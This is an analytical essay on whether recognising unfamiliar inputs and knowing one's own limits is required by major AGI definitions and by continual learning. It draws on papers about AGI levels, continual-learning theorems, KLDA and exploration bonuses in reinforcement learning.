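None of the main definitions of AGI mentions OOD recognition by name. Some include the broader ability to know one's own limits, others count it indirectly, and others leave it out. An ability that a definition lists is necessary if a system has to match people at every listed ability. It may not be necessary if the system only has to do well at most of them or reach a high total score, because strength in one ability can then make up for weakness in another.

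### Definitions that include metacognition

An early definition contained something similar. In 2001, Shane Legg proposed the term "artificial general intelligence" as the title of a book that Ben Goertzel was preparing. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori et al., 2026) quotes the book's description of AGI systems as having "a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control", along with the ability to solve varied problems and learn to solve new ones. Self-understanding could well include knowing one's limits, but the phrase is too vague to test.

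Legg and other researchers at Google DeepMind have since been more specific. In *Position*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) set out principles for defining AGI and a scale of levels from "Emerging" to "Superhuman". They call metacognitive abilities, such as learning new tasks and knowing when to ask a person for clarification or help, "key prerequisites for systems to achieve generality". They explain that knowing when to ask involves awareness of the limits of one's own abilities, including calibration.

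They justify the two examples differently. They argue that a system must be able to learn new skills because nobody can prepare it in advance for every possible use, which is a version of the attainment claim. They include knowing when to ask for help because it supports alignment (making a system do what people want) and appropriate interaction with people. This reason is closer to the safety claim, and it doesn't show that a system that never asked for help would lack generality.

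The levels are also less strict than the word "prerequisites" suggests. A "Competent AGI" has to perform at least as well as the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks. Morris and colleagues doubt that a system should have to pass every task in a benchmark, since individual people couldn't, and they leave open whether metacognitive tasks should be compulsory. In September 2023 they classed ChatGPT, Bard and Llama 2 as "Emerging AGI", the lowest level, although chatbots of that time were often bad at judging their own answers. They evidently didn't treat that ability as compulsory for the lowest level.

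They connect it more firmly with autonomy, which they rate on a separate scale. They suggest that a system may only do well as a collaborator or an independent agent if it has skills such as knowing when to ask for help. On this view, a system without the ability might still be an AGI, but people would have to supervise it more closely.

Burnell and colleagues set a stricter standard. They divide cognition into ten faculties, including perception, memory, reasoning and metacognition. Metacognition covers knowing one's limitations, calibration, noticing errors and changing strategy in response. They propose testing systems on every faculty and comparing the results with those of a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. In their view, a system that lagged behind people in any of the ten would clearly fail to match the generality of human intelligence, so excellent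 reasoning could not make up for poor metacognition.

A system could still make up for a weakness within a faculty under the simplest scoring method they mention, which combines the results of all the faculty's tests. For example, tracking its own learning very well could offset poor knowledge of its limits. The required level may also be fairly low, since people often misjudge what they know. The item on their list closest to OOD recognition is the ability to turn towards new stimuli or changes in the environment, much like the orienting response, but it belongs to a different faculty, attention. A system could therefore do well on metacognition and still be bad at noticing novelty.

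Burnell and colleagues present the ten faculties as a hypothesis. They think some aspects of human cognition probably don't matter for artificial systems, and they acknowledge that researchers still have to show how a weakness in each faculty affects performance on real tasks. Good tests of metacognition are also scarce. The paper's conclusion about lagging systems therefore follows from its choice of human cognition as the standard, and doesn't show that a system with poor metacognition would do badly at anything else.

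### Can a rule about capabilities require self-knowledge?

Morris and colleagues want definitions to focus on capabilities rather than processes, which is why they don't require consciousness. Burnell and colleagues likewise consider what a system can accomplish, regardless of how. This rule, found in both DeepMind papers, seems to exclude metacognition as a requirement, because metacognition concerns a system's own cognitive processes.

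The conflict mostly disappears if examiners test metacognition through behaviour. They could give a system 50 questions it can answer and 50 it can't, and let it ask for help. A system that asked for help with 45 of the unanswerable questions and only 5 of the others would show a good knowledge of its limits, regardless of its internal mechanism. *Metacognition Should Be the Scientific Framework for Bounded and Effective Self-Governance* (Ji, Grossmann and Karimi, 2026) defines metacognition functionally, without requiring conscious introspection. Under its definition, monitoring is metacognitive only if the system can use the result to evaluate or control what it does. This excludes an OOD score that no later step uses, but includes Gemma 2's internal signal for unknown names, which affects whether the model declines to answer.

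A behavioural test would need private questions, as Burnell and colleagues recommend, because a system could memorise which public questions to decline. The test would also have to cover varied subjects, because a monitor that works for trivia may fail for programming.

A definition based purely on capabilities can consistently include a separate test of metacognition, because telling others which of one's answers to trust is itself a cognitive task that people do and value. If knowing one's limits only helped a system to solve problems, a separate test would count the same thing twice, since the system's problem-solving score should already reflect that benefit. But an admission of uncertainty can be useful to other people even if it doesn't improve the answer. For example, a patient whose doctor says "I'm not sure about this" can get a second opinion.

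In *Imagining and building wise machines*, Johnson, Karimi and colleagues (2024) make a different case for metacognition. They describe wisdom as a set of strategies for problems that analysis alone can't solve. Some of these problems involve values that can't be compared, some are chaotic, and some are out-of-distribution because they lie far beyond a person's experience. As an example of the last kind, they describe a world-class cardiologist who consults a much more junior colleague because the colleague knows more about the patient's history. The rules "trust your judgement" and "trust knowledgeable experts" can conflict here, and neither determines which to follow. Johnson and colleagues argue that people need metacognition to choose between such rules, look for missing information and check that the outcome makes sense.

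Johnson and colleagues predict, but have not shown experimentally, that a wise AI would lower its confidence in novel situations and cope better with them. They also hold that AI has become smarter without becoming correspondingly wiser. If they are right, intelligence can grow a good deal while metacognition stays weak, so their case supports a definitional requirement only if wisdom counts as part of general intelligence. Counting it would make the DeepMind rule hard to keep. They argue that a test of wisdom has to examine the reasoning as well as the outcome, because a system can reach a good decision for the wrong reasons.

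### Hallucination as a memory problem

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI whose cognitive abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. It divides cognition into ten parts, taken from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that psychologists derived from the statistics of many ability tests. Metacognition is not one of the ten. Dan Hendrycks, Kimin Lee, Yarin Gal and Matthias Hein, who all co-wrote the paper, have done prominent work on OOD inputs, so they almost certainly knew about the problem of recognising them.

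Each part is worth 10 points, and a score of 100 means AGI. GPT-4 scored 27 and GPT-5 scored 57. In August 2026 the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only these two models, so readers can infer little from these scores about the leading systems of late 2026.

The definition by Hendrycks and colleagues covers knowing one's limits mainly through hallucination, which they treat as a failure to retrieve facts accurately from long-term memory. Avoiding hallucination is worth 4 points, and both models scored 0. One sample question is how Napoleon won his South African campaign, and the correct response is that he never campaigned there. A system could give this response because it knows Napoleon's career thoroughly, or because it notices that it has no record of such a campaign. Only the second involves recognising a gap in its knowledge, and the score doesn't distinguish between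 them.

A system can earn a few other points by noticing that something is odd. The visual tests include finding anomalies in pictures and judging whether a video is physically plausible. One point for reasoning depends on a card-sorting test in which the right rule changes without warning, and GPT-5 scored 0 on it. These tests come closer to OOD recognition than a trivia question does, but a system could spot a five-legged dog in a picture and still not notice when a question is beyond its knowledge.

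A system that was perfect apart from hallucination would score 96, so strictly it would not be an AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues say that researchers have to solve hallucination before a model can reach 100. Still, 96 sounds very close. They warn that a total can hide a critical failure, such as when a system scores 90 but can't store any new memories, and they recommend reporting the scores for all ten parts. Their warning applies to hallucination too, because a tendency to invent missing answers can affect every subject, so a loss of 4 points may understate the damage.

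The two ten-part frameworks also differ on whether a system gets credit for abilities that come from tools. Hendrycks and colleagues call it a "capability contortion" when developers reduce hallucination by giving a model a search tool, because the tool hides a weakness in the model's own memory. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including any built-in tools. If developers attached a separate OOD detector to a model that couldn't recognise its own limits, Burnell and colleagues would presumably credit the combined system, while Hendrycks and colleagues might consider the detector another contortion.

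### Learning efficiency and universal intelligence

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet defined intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires skills over a range of tasks, rather than by a list of human faculties. His definition takes into account the system's built-in knowledge, its experience and how much generalisation the tasks require. High skill alone is weak evidence of intelligence, because unlimited practice can produce it. If two systems start with the same knowledge and reach the same standard at a new game, one after 10 practice games and the other after 10,000, the first is more intelligent by this definition.

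Chollet's definition centres on new tasks but does not require a system to recognise that they are new. The ARC-AGI benchmarks, which the definition inspired, show how a system could handle new tasks without recognising them as new. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes the third version as a test that combines novelty, ambiguity, planning and adaptation. If every task in a test is new, a system can treat everything as unfamiliar without doing worse. In ordinary use, the same system would waste effort relearning what it already knew. Recognising novelty may therefore make learning more efficient when old and new tasks are mixed, but the definition does not settle whether it has this effect.

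*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of AGI definitions, warns that Chollet's approach may be too narrow, because the benchmark could measure only skill at one class of abstract puzzle. Definitions based on performance may instead be so loose that existing systems already meet them.

Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed the most general definition in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They score an agent π by how much reward it earns across all computable environments, meaning all those that a computer program could simulate:

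Υ(π) = Σ_{μ ∈ E} 2^(−K(μ)) × V_μ^π

E is the set of environments, and V_μ^π is the total reward the agent can expect in environment μ, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates μ. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so simple environments count for much more than complicated ones.

No term in the formula refers to self-knowledge, which matters only through its effect on rewards. Take three environments with K equal to 3, 5 and 10, whose weights are 1/8, 1/32 and 1/1,024. In the third, the rules change partway through, and an agent that doesn't notice earns nothing. An agent that earns 0.8 in the first two environments and 0 in the third scores 0.1250. A more careful agent notices the change and earns 0.8 in the third, but its caution lowers its reward in each of the other two to 0.79. It scores 0.1242, so the definition rates it as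 slightly less intelligent. Other numbers could easily reverse the result, especially since some rule changes are simple to describe and would have more weight. The example shows only that the caution needed to recognise change can lower an agent's overall score. Even the agent with the highest possible score, an ideal Bayesian learner called AIXI, has no separate novelty detector.

Legg and Hutter base their weights on Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports their focus on decisions in many environments but rejects this justification. The objection matters for novelty because, under this weighting, failures in complicated environments lower the score only slightly, and those environments may include many of the unexpected situations that real systems face. Legg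 and Veness (2011) explain in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that the score can only be approached in the limit, not calculated exactly, which makes it hard to turn into a practical test.

Legg co-wrote this definition and both DeepMind papers. Only the DeepMind papers, which came later, require a system to know its limits, perhaps because they use human cognition as their reference point.

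### Has AGI already arrived?

A system that is bad at knowing its limits may already count as an AGI, depending on the definition. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (Noema, 2023) that leading models had achieved generality, which they considered the key property. Morris and colleagues objected that a general system must also perform reliably. Chen, Belkin and colleagues renewed the claim in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (*Nature*, February 2026), concluding that current language models already have general intelligence.

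Chen and colleagues start from a common informal definition, under which a generally intelligent system can do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. According to Erika Johnson's article for the University of California, they think such a system need not be perfect, master every field, think as people do or surpass them, because no individual person meets the first two conditions and the others are irrelevant to generality. They then apply three tiers of evidence. The first is ordinary literacy and conversation. In one Turing test, judges took GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time. The second tier is expert performance, such as winning gold medals at academic olympiads, and the third is revolutionary scientific discovery, which few people ever achieve. Chen and colleagues hold that the leading models have reached the first two tiers, and that people get credit for general intelligence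 on much weaker evidence.

*Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a discussion on the philosophy site Daily Nous, quotes a reply to the objection that AI systems hallucinate. The reply is that hallucination is becoming less common, and that in any case people also have false memories and perceptual illusions, which they often assert confidently.

This shows that a generally intelligent system can make confident mistakes, but not that it could be unable to tell when it is likely to be mistaken. Two systems that each get 20 out of 100 questions wrong can differ in this ability: one might express doubt about 15 of its errors and the other about none. A reader on Daily Nous similarly argues that a philosophy professor could say roughly where their own answers are weak, while a language model's errors are completely unpredictable. The claim about language models goes too far, because ChatGPT's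 confidence separated right guesses about sketches from wrong ones almost as well as people's did. Chen and colleagues' comparison with people would be more convincing if it covered the ability to recognise likely errors as well as the errors themselves. Their definition also leaves room for dispute, because judging one's own answers could be one of the few exceptions that "almost all" allows.

Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Gary Marcus replied in *Nature* and published a longer version online. They argue in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that success on benchmarks is not evidence of flexible and reliable performance in new conditions, and that very different processes can produce similar behaviour. Their most relevant evidence comes from a study in which people and language models rated the reliability of news sources. The ratings often agreed, but when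 the evidence was mixed or incomplete, people frequently lowered their confidence or withheld judgement, while the models tended to give confident ratings even when the uncertainty was explicitly flagged in the input.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues use this study to argue against judging intelligence by behaviour alone. But withholding judgement is itself behaviour, and a test that scored confidence would have detected the difference. The finding is therefore consistent with the DeepMind rule, and supports improving behavioural tests more than abandoning them. It covers one kind of task and models from 2025 or earlier. Rating a poorly documented news source also involves weighing evidence, and need not involve an unfamiliar input.

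They also accuse Chen and colleagues of weakening the original meaning of AGI, which they describe as robust competence across many environments and in new situations. The history only partly supports requiring self-knowledge. Goertzel's book mentioned self-understanding, but Legg and Hutter's formula rewards success in many environments and does not require a system to recognise unfamiliar ones. Robust competence in new situations is mainly OOD generalisation, which a system could in principle have without OOD recognition.

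The philosopher Tim Maudlin raises a more basic objection in the discussion on Daily Nous. An enormous look-up table could, in principle, contain a suitable response to every possible conversation, but nobody would call it intelligent. If Maudlin is right, no behavioural definition is sufficient. Adding a test of metacognition would not help, because the table could also contain "I don't know" wherever that was the appropriate response.

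### Odd failures and general blindness

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, explain why a bizarre mistake need not count against general intelligence. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and consider it more general when it covers a wider range of goals and environments. On this account, generality is a matter of degree, and there is no natural way to combine all its dimensions into a single score. AI systems work very differently from people, so we should expect them to surpass people at some tasks and fail at others that people find trivial.

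Chilson and Schwitzgebel apply this principle to adversarial examples, which are pictures altered too slightly for people to notice but enough to make a classifier give an absurd label. Critics take such errors as proof that the classifier doesn't understand what it sees. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare them to optical illusions, which nobody treats as proof that people lack general intelligence. They also argue that, by the same principle, a high score on an IQ test doesn't show that a machine has broad abilities.

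The comparison with illusions is fair for a single mistake but works less well for an inability to recognise one's limits. People can discover many of their blind spots and allow for them. For example, someone who suspects that two lines only look different in length can measure them and overrule the impression. A system that could never discover its blind spots would have a weakness that affected how it handled all its other weaknesses. Showing that a system has this weakness would require failures across many subjects and kinds of novelty, not just a few amusing examples. Even then, Chilson and Schwitzgebel could reply that the weakness narrows the range of environments in which the system succeeds, but that the system might still be very general overall.

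*Turing cycles* (2026), a blog reply to Chen and colleagues, notes that they slip from "general intelligence" to "AGI". Chilson and Schwitzgebel presume that apes have general intelligence, whereas "AGI" usually means something close to human level. A system that fell short of human self-knowledge could therefore have general intelligence in the looser sense without being an AGI.

### What a definition can settle

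The table shows what each approach implies for a system that matches people at everything except knowing its limits.

| Definition | Where knowing one's limits comes in | Would the system qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Knowing when to ask for help | Left open |
| Burnell and colleagues | Part of metacognition, one of ten faculties | No, if its overall metacognition is below the human level |
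| Hendrycks and colleagues | Mainly avoiding hallucination, 4 points out of 100 | No, but it could score about 96 |
| *On the Measure of Intelligence* | Only through its effect on learning | Yes, if it learned new skills efficiently enough |
| *Universal Intelligence* | Only through its effect on rewards | The score has no pass mark |
| Chen and colleagues | Not a separate requirement | Probably |

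Whether the definitional claim is true therefore depends on the definition, and choosing the framework of Burnell and colleagues makes it true. If AGI means matching what people can do, there is a good reason to choose a definition of that kind. People tell one another, however imperfectly, which of their own answers to trust, and a system that could not do this at all would lack a useful human ability. This supports requiring a system to have some knowledge of its own limits, but not a high AUROC on photographs of unfamiliar classes, which none of these definitions mentions.

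A definition can also specify which people to compare a system with, and whether an attached detector counts as part of it. Whether a system without the ability would do worse at anything else depends on how learning and acting work, not on the definition. If systems that fail to recognise novelty also learn inefficiently or earn little reward when circumstances change, they will score badly under Chollet's definition and under Legg and Hutter's, even though neither mentions self-knowledge. If they learn and act just as well without recognising novelty, the case for including the ability in a definition rests mainly on its value to the people who rely on the systems' answers.

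## Can a system keep learning without recognising what is new?

One argument for the attainment claim is that general intelligence requires continual learning, and continual learning requires OOD recognition. Continual learning means acquiring new knowledge and skills over time without losing the old ones.

Park (2026), in *Hippocampal Explicit Memory Is the Cornerstone for AGI*, defends a claim close to the first step. Language models change their weights gradually over many examples, much as people form habits, but people can also remember an event after experiencing it once. Park argues that AGI needs this faster kind of memory because long-term planning and metacognition depend on it. But Park notes that people with damage to the hippocampus, a brain region that stores new events, can keep their general knowledge and normal language. The first step is therefore more convincing as a claim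 about gaining competence, or keeping it as the world changes, than about having it at a given moment.

The second step has a theorem behind it.

### A theorem about learning in stages

Class-incremental learning means learning new classes in stages, then telling all of them apart without being told which stage an input came from. Suppose a network learns to tell cats from dogs, then cars from trucks once the animal pictures are no longer available. Training on vehicles changes weights that the network needs for animals, so it may lose the ability to tell cats from dogs, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Even if it forgets nothing, it has never been trained to tell a cat from a car. This second problem disappears if someone tells the network which stage, or task, each test picture belongs to, and existing methods can then prevent nearly all forgetting.

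Kim, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *A Theoretical Study on Solving Continual Learning*, split the problem into choosing the right class within a task and identifying the task. They assume that no input belongs to two classes or two tasks. A picture can then be a dog only if it belongs to the animal task, so

P(dog | x) = P(dog | x, animals) × P(animals | x)

If the two probabilities on the right are 0.9 and 0.8, the network gives "dog" a probability of 0.72. The usual training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the right class, and logarithms turn products into sums:

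−ln 0.72 = −ln 0.9 − ln 0.8, or about 0.33 = 0.11 + 0.22

The total loss is exactly the loss from choosing the class plus the loss from identifying the task. However well the network tells dogs from cats, its total loss can't fall below 0.22 unless it gets better at telling animals from vehicles.

Kim and colleagues connect this with OOD detection by giving each task its own detector, which treats the classes of all other tasks as unfamiliar. Good detectors are enough to identify the task, because dividing each detector's score by the sum of all the scores gives a probability for each task. Suppose every detector gives 0.95 to inputs from its own task and 0.05 to the rest. With two tasks, the correct task's probability is 0.95. With ten, it falls to 0.95 / (0.95 + 9 × 0.05), or about 0.68, so the detectors have to improve as tasks are added.

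The proof that detection is also necessary starts with a finished classifier and derives a detector from it. Suppose the classifier gives a picture of a dog 0.72 for "dog", 0.08 for "cat", 0.15 for "truck" and 0.05 for "car". The two animal probabilities add up to 0.80, which serves as the score of an animal detector. This score can't be lower than the probability of "dog" alone, so the detector's loss can't exceed the classifier's. A good class-incremental classifier therefore always contains a good detector for each task, even if nobody built one separately.

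### What better detectors achieved

Kim and colleagues tested the theory with HAT, a method that prevents forgetting by reserving parts of the network for each task. They combined it with two OOD detectors. ODIN adjusts a trained network's inputs and outputs, while CSI changes the training and treats rotated copies of the training images as unfamiliar. The AUROC below measures how well each task's detector separates its own classes from those of the other tasks.

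| Pictures | Number of tasks | AUROC, ODIN | AUROC, CSI | Accuracy, ODIN | Accuracy, CSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5 | 82.5% | 91.2% | 62.6% | 87.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 10 | 77.8% | 84.5% | 41.2% | 63.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 20 | 75.4% | 86.5% | 25.8% | 54.6% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 10 | 71.8% | 78.5% | 30.0% | 47.1% |

Part of these large gains came from CSI making the network better at choosing between classes within a task. With CIFAR-100 split into ten tasks, accuracy when the network was told the task rose from 84% to 92%. Dividing the overall accuracy by this figure gives the share of those correctly classified pictures for which the network also found the right task without help. That share rose from 49% to 69%, so most of the gain came from identifying the task.

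However, AUROC is a poor guide for comparing different methods. LwF, an older method, had an AUROC of 88.3% on the same test, higher than HAT with CSI, but an accuracy of only 45.3%. AUROC compares scores within each detector, whereas choosing a task requires comparing scores across detectors. LwF's scores strongly favoured recent tasks. When Kim and colleagues applied ODIN to LwF, its AUROC fell slightly but its accuracy rose to 51.8%, apparently because ODIN reduced this bias.

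### Telling old classes apart and noticing new ones

The theorem does not show that a continual learner trained only on animals and vehicles must recognise a teapot as new. Suppose separate detectors give the teapot 0.1 for animals and 0.2 for vehicles. Both scores are low, which suggests that the teapot belongs to neither group. Dividing each score by their sum gives 0.33 and 0.67, which hides the fact that both were low. Softmax similarly discards the overall level of the logits. Losing this information does no harm in class-incremental learning, where every test picture belongs to a class the network has learned.

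In a longer version of the work, Kim, Xiao and colleagues (2023), in *Open-World Continual Learning*, make this limit explicit. They call detection among the tasks already learned "closed-world" and detection of anything else "open-world", and they state that ordinary class-incremental learning requires only the closed-world kind. They also prove a theorem for learners that face unknown classes. If s_k is the score from the detector for task k, they set

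P(unknown | x) = Π_k (1 − s_k) / [Σ_k s_k + Π_k (1 − s_k)]

For the teapot, the product is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 and the scores sum to 0.3, so the probability of "unknown" is 0.72/(0.72 + 0.3), or about 0.71. Open-world detection is necessary in this version only because the task now includes labelling unknown inputs as unknown. The theorem can't show that a learner has to take on that task.

Both theorems also describe a classifier only after it has been trained. *Learnability and Algorithm for Continual Learning* (2023) addresses the learning process and proves that class-incremental learning is possible if OOD detection is learnable, but OOD detection is learnable only under certain restrictions.

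A more recent method needs no separate detector at all. Momeni and Liu (2025), in *Achieving Upper Bound Accuracy of Joint Training in Continual Learning*, describe a technique called KLDA that leaves a large pretrained model unchanged and uses it only to compute features. The system stores the same statistics as the Mahalanobis detector, the class averages μ_m and a shared covariance matrix Σ. It then picks the class with the highest score:

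score_m(x) = xᵀΣ⁻¹μ_m − ½ μ_mᵀΣ⁻¹μ_m

Learning a class only adds to these statistics, so the system has no trained weights to overwrite. KLDA first expands the features so that the classes are easier to separate. A version that combines several copies of KLDA was 96.6% accurate on CLINC150 after learning its 150 request types in ten stages. The same language model reached 95.3% when trained on all the types at once, and 42% when trained on the stages one after another with no protection against forgetting. On images, KLDA was slightly less accurate than training on everything at once, with 88.8% against 90.3% on CIFAR-100 and 83.2% against 86.4% on Tiny ImageNet.

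Momeni and Liu regard the bell curve around each class as an implicit OOD detector, because inputs far from it get a low likelihood. The curves do contain this information, but the decision rule doesn't use it. The rule leaves out P(x), the overall probability of the input, because it is the same for every class. Suppose a single feature has a variance of 1 within each class and averages 0 for cats and 4 for dogs. The score for "dog" then exceeds the score for "cat" by 4x − 8. A typical dog, at x = 4, gets a 99.97% probability of being a dog. An input at x = 10 is six standard deviations from the average dog, yet it gets an even higher probability. The Mahalanobis distance would flag this input. The system therefore has the information needed to recognise novelty but can learn and classify without using it.

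KLDA also depends on pretrained features that suit the new classes. *Continual Learning Using a Kernel-Based Method Over Foundation Models* (2024), which introduced KLDA, suggests adapting the pretrained model on a large dataset from the new field when the features are unsuitable. KLDA does not detect when this adaptation is needed, so an engineer has to.

### Deciding what to learn

In all these experiments, people supply the new classes and label them. Without that help, a learner would have to find out for itself that there is something to learn. *AI Autonomy* (Liu, Mazumder and colleagues, 2022) bases its case for novelty detection on this point, using the example of a robot that greets hotel guests. When the robot sees a face it doesn't know, it asks the guest's name, takes some pictures and learns to recognise the guest next time, without an engineer having to retrain it.

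Liu and colleagues add that once the robot detects something new, it has to work out what kind of thing it is, since it should learn the face of a guest with luggage but can ignore a courier. It may also need to notice familiar things in unlikely places, such as a deer in a crowded city street, which a detector for new classes would miss.

The robot could learn the same names without any detector by asking everyone it meets. Suppose it sees 1,000 people in a week and 20 of them are new. Asking everyone takes 1,000 questions. With a detector that catches 90% of the new guests and wrongly flags 5% of the others, the robot would ask 18 + 49 = 67 questions and learn 18 new names. The detector saves 933 questions but misses two guests. A receptionist could also introduce each new arrival. In this example, recognising novelty saves effort and removes the need for a teacher, but the robot can learn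 without it.

Liu and van der Schaar (2025) argue in *Truly Self-Improving Agents Require Intrinsic Metacognitive Learning* that an agent meant to acquire new abilities with little supervision has to judge its own abilities and the demands of a task, plan what to learn and how, and evaluate whether its plan worked. Today, people usually design these steps in advance. Liu and van der Schaar expect fixed designs to fail in two ways. A procedure that improves reasoning may not work for motor skills, and a procedure that suits a weak agent may stop helping as the agent improves, for example when its ability to solve problems outgrows its ability to check the solutions.

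Two of their examples show what self-assessment might add. STaR trains a language model on its own reasoning whenever that reasoning leads to the right answer. The model improves without judging itself because its answers are checked against an answer key, but this limits it to problems with known answers. Voyager, an agent that plays the computer game Minecraft, keeps a library of the skills it has learned and chooses its next task based on them. It did better than versions that followed a curriculum written by experts. However, knowing which tools it can already make is different from noticing that a situation is unfamiliar, so Voyager is better evidence for the value of self-knowledge in general than for the value of OOD recognition.

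Liu and van der Schaar say their hypothesis still needs rigorous, systematic study. They also warn that an agent working entirely alone could get stuck in unproductive loops, and they prefer to divide the work between agents and people. Amiri Golilarz, Penchala and Rahimi (2025), in *Bridging the Gap*, are less cautious. They claim that systems unable to model their own ignorance "cannot meaningfully advance toward autonomous, self-directed learning", and that current systems lack this ability. They offer no experiments, and their claim about current systems is too strong, since Ferrando and colleagues found internal signals for unknown names in Gemma 2.

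### Rewarding an agent for finding something new

The best experimental evidence that novelty helps learning comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from rewards. If rewards are rare, an agent that acts at random may never find one. A common remedy is to add a bonus to the reward when the agent reaches a new situation. When there are few possible situations, the program can count visits to each one and give a bonus of 1/√n on the n-th visit, which is 1 the first time and 0.1 the hundredth. In a video game almost every screen is slightly different, so counting doesn't work.

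Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, replaced the count with a prediction error. One network, f, has random weights that never change, and it turns each screen into a list of numbers. A second network, f̂, learns to produce the same numbers from the screens the agent has already seen. The bonus for a screen x is

‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖²

The second network has been trained on familiar screens, so its error is small on those and usually larger on unfamiliar ones. The error is therefore an OOD score relative to the agent's own history. Burda and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits and found that the error on a digit fell as they added more examples of it to the training data.

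Earlier methods rewarded the agent for failing to predict what would happen next. Such an agent can get stuck in front of a television showing static, because static is always unpredictable. Something similar happened when Burda and colleagues tested one in the video game Montezuma's Revenge. The game sometimes repeated the agent's last action at random, so the agent could never predict whether one more step would take it into the next room, and it went back and forth between two rooms. Random network distillation avoids this by rewarding the agent for failing to predict the output of a fixed network, which always gives the same output for the same screen.

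The table compares average scores in six games known for rare rewards.

| Game | Agent without bonus | Agent with bonus | Average person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 2,497 | 8,152 | 4,753 |
| Venture | 0 | 1,859 | 1,188 |
| Private Eye | 105 | 8,666 | 69,571 |
| Gravitar | 3,426 | 3,906 | 3,351 |
| Solaris | 3,387 | 3,282 | 12,327 |
| Pitfall! | 0 | −3 | 6,464 |

The bonus made a large difference in three games and little or none in the other three. An agent that received the bonus but no information about its score still found more than half of the 24 rooms in the first level of Montezuma's Revenge. But the bonus did not help much with long-term planning. To finish the level, the agent has to save two keys for the last room by leaving some easy doors locked, which it rarely did. It also tended to put itself in danger, for example by jumping back and forth over a moving skull,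 perhaps because dangerous situations were rare in its experience.

These results show that seeking novelty can make learning much faster, but they don't show that learning is impossible without it. Even an agent acting at random finds the first key in Montezuma's Revenge once every few hundred thousand steps. Other programs matched human experts by learning from recordings of people playing, so people had already done the exploring for them.

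### Learning without a detector

Several common methods for learning new material don't use an explicit novelty detector. The question for each is whether something else in the process identifies what is new.

In replay, the system stores some old examples and mixes them with the new ones during training. It can choose them at random, so it doesn't need to judge whether an example is novel. If it keeps everything, replay becomes ordinary training on all the data. *Forget Forgetting* (2025) reports that a large store greatly reduces forgetting but also makes the network less able to learn new tasks. Results are weaker with a small store. In the ten-task CIFAR-100 test of 2022, the best replay method kept 2,000 pictures and was 53.7% accurate, while HAT with CSI kept none and reached 63.3%. Kim and colleagues point out that the stored examples act as unfamiliar examples for the current task,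 so replay does implicitly train the network to detect unfamiliar inputs. But the network learns the boundary between old and new classes, which wouldn't necessarily help it notice an object that belongs to neither, such as a teapot.

A language model can also learn from material in its prompt without changing its weights. *CL-bench* (2026) tests this with 1,899 tasks that depend on information in the prompt, such as an unfamiliar system of rules. The best model tested, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7% of them, though newer models may do much better. *From Context to Skills* (2026) aims to improve performance by having a model set itself practice tasks on each document and extract reusable skills. In both cases the user chooses the document, so the model doesn't have to discover that there is something to learn, but it does have to follow the document when it conflicts with what the model learned in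 training. Noticing the conflict would help, but a general habit of following the document might be enough. The larger limitation is that the model loses what it has learned when the conversation ends, unless something saves it.

An agent can store every conversation in an external memory without deciding what is new, but this moves the recognition step from storage to retrieval. When the agent searches for the entry most similar to its current task, the search always returns something, just as the cat-and-dog classifier always returns a label. Unless the agent can tell that nothing in the memory fits, it will sometimes act on irrelevant advice.

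The recognition step is easiest to see in models that update an internal memory as they read. *Titans* (2025) introduced a design in which surprising inputs change the memory more. Suppose the memory is a single number, w = 3, used to predict the next value, v. The squared error is (w − v)², and its slope with respect to w is 2(w − v). If v is 3, the slope is zero and the memory stays the same. If v is 7, the slope is −8, and subtracting 0.1 times the slope moves w to 3.8. *ATLAS* (2025) reports that almost all existing designs of this type use some measure of surprise, but adds that surprise is an imperfect guide because an event can be worth remembering even if it doesn't stay surprising for long. It is hard to judge how well the original design works, since *Titans Revisited* (2025) found the results difficult to reproduce without the code and some details of the method.

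Developers can instead retrain a model at regular intervals, so that neither they nor the model has to detect that the world has changed. *TiC-LM* (2025) simulates this by giving a language model 114 monthly collections of web pages, one at a time, and compares ways of updating it in more than 150 experiments. But regular retraining works partly because people write web pages about new events and discoveries. A robot in an unexplored place would have no such text.

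### Does the argument go through?

The two-step argument fails as it stands because it uses "continual learning" in two senses. In the first step, the term means building up knowledge in a changing world, but in the theorem that supports the second step, it means sorting inputs into classes the system has already been taught. The theorem requires a learner to tell those classes apart, and KLDA does this well with a rule that can give its highest confidence to inputs far from everything KLDA has learned.

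If the argument requires only that a learner react to novelty in some way, nearly every system already meets the requirement. A defender could argue that every successful learner reacts this way, as the memory in *Titans* does, but so does almost any neural network, because ordinary training changes the weights more when the error is larger. By this standard, even the cat-and-dog classifier recognises novelty while it is learning, though it still labels aeroplanes as dogs afterwards. The reaction also depends on the system receiving the right answer, and it is as strong for random noise as for something worth learning.

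The claim is more plausible if limited to a learner that has no teacher, can't study everything equally and encounters mostly familiar inputs. The hotel robot's 933 saved questions and the scores in Montezuma's Revenge suggest that such a learner gains a lot from recognising novelty. In a large enough world, it could depend on that saving to learn anything useful in the time available.

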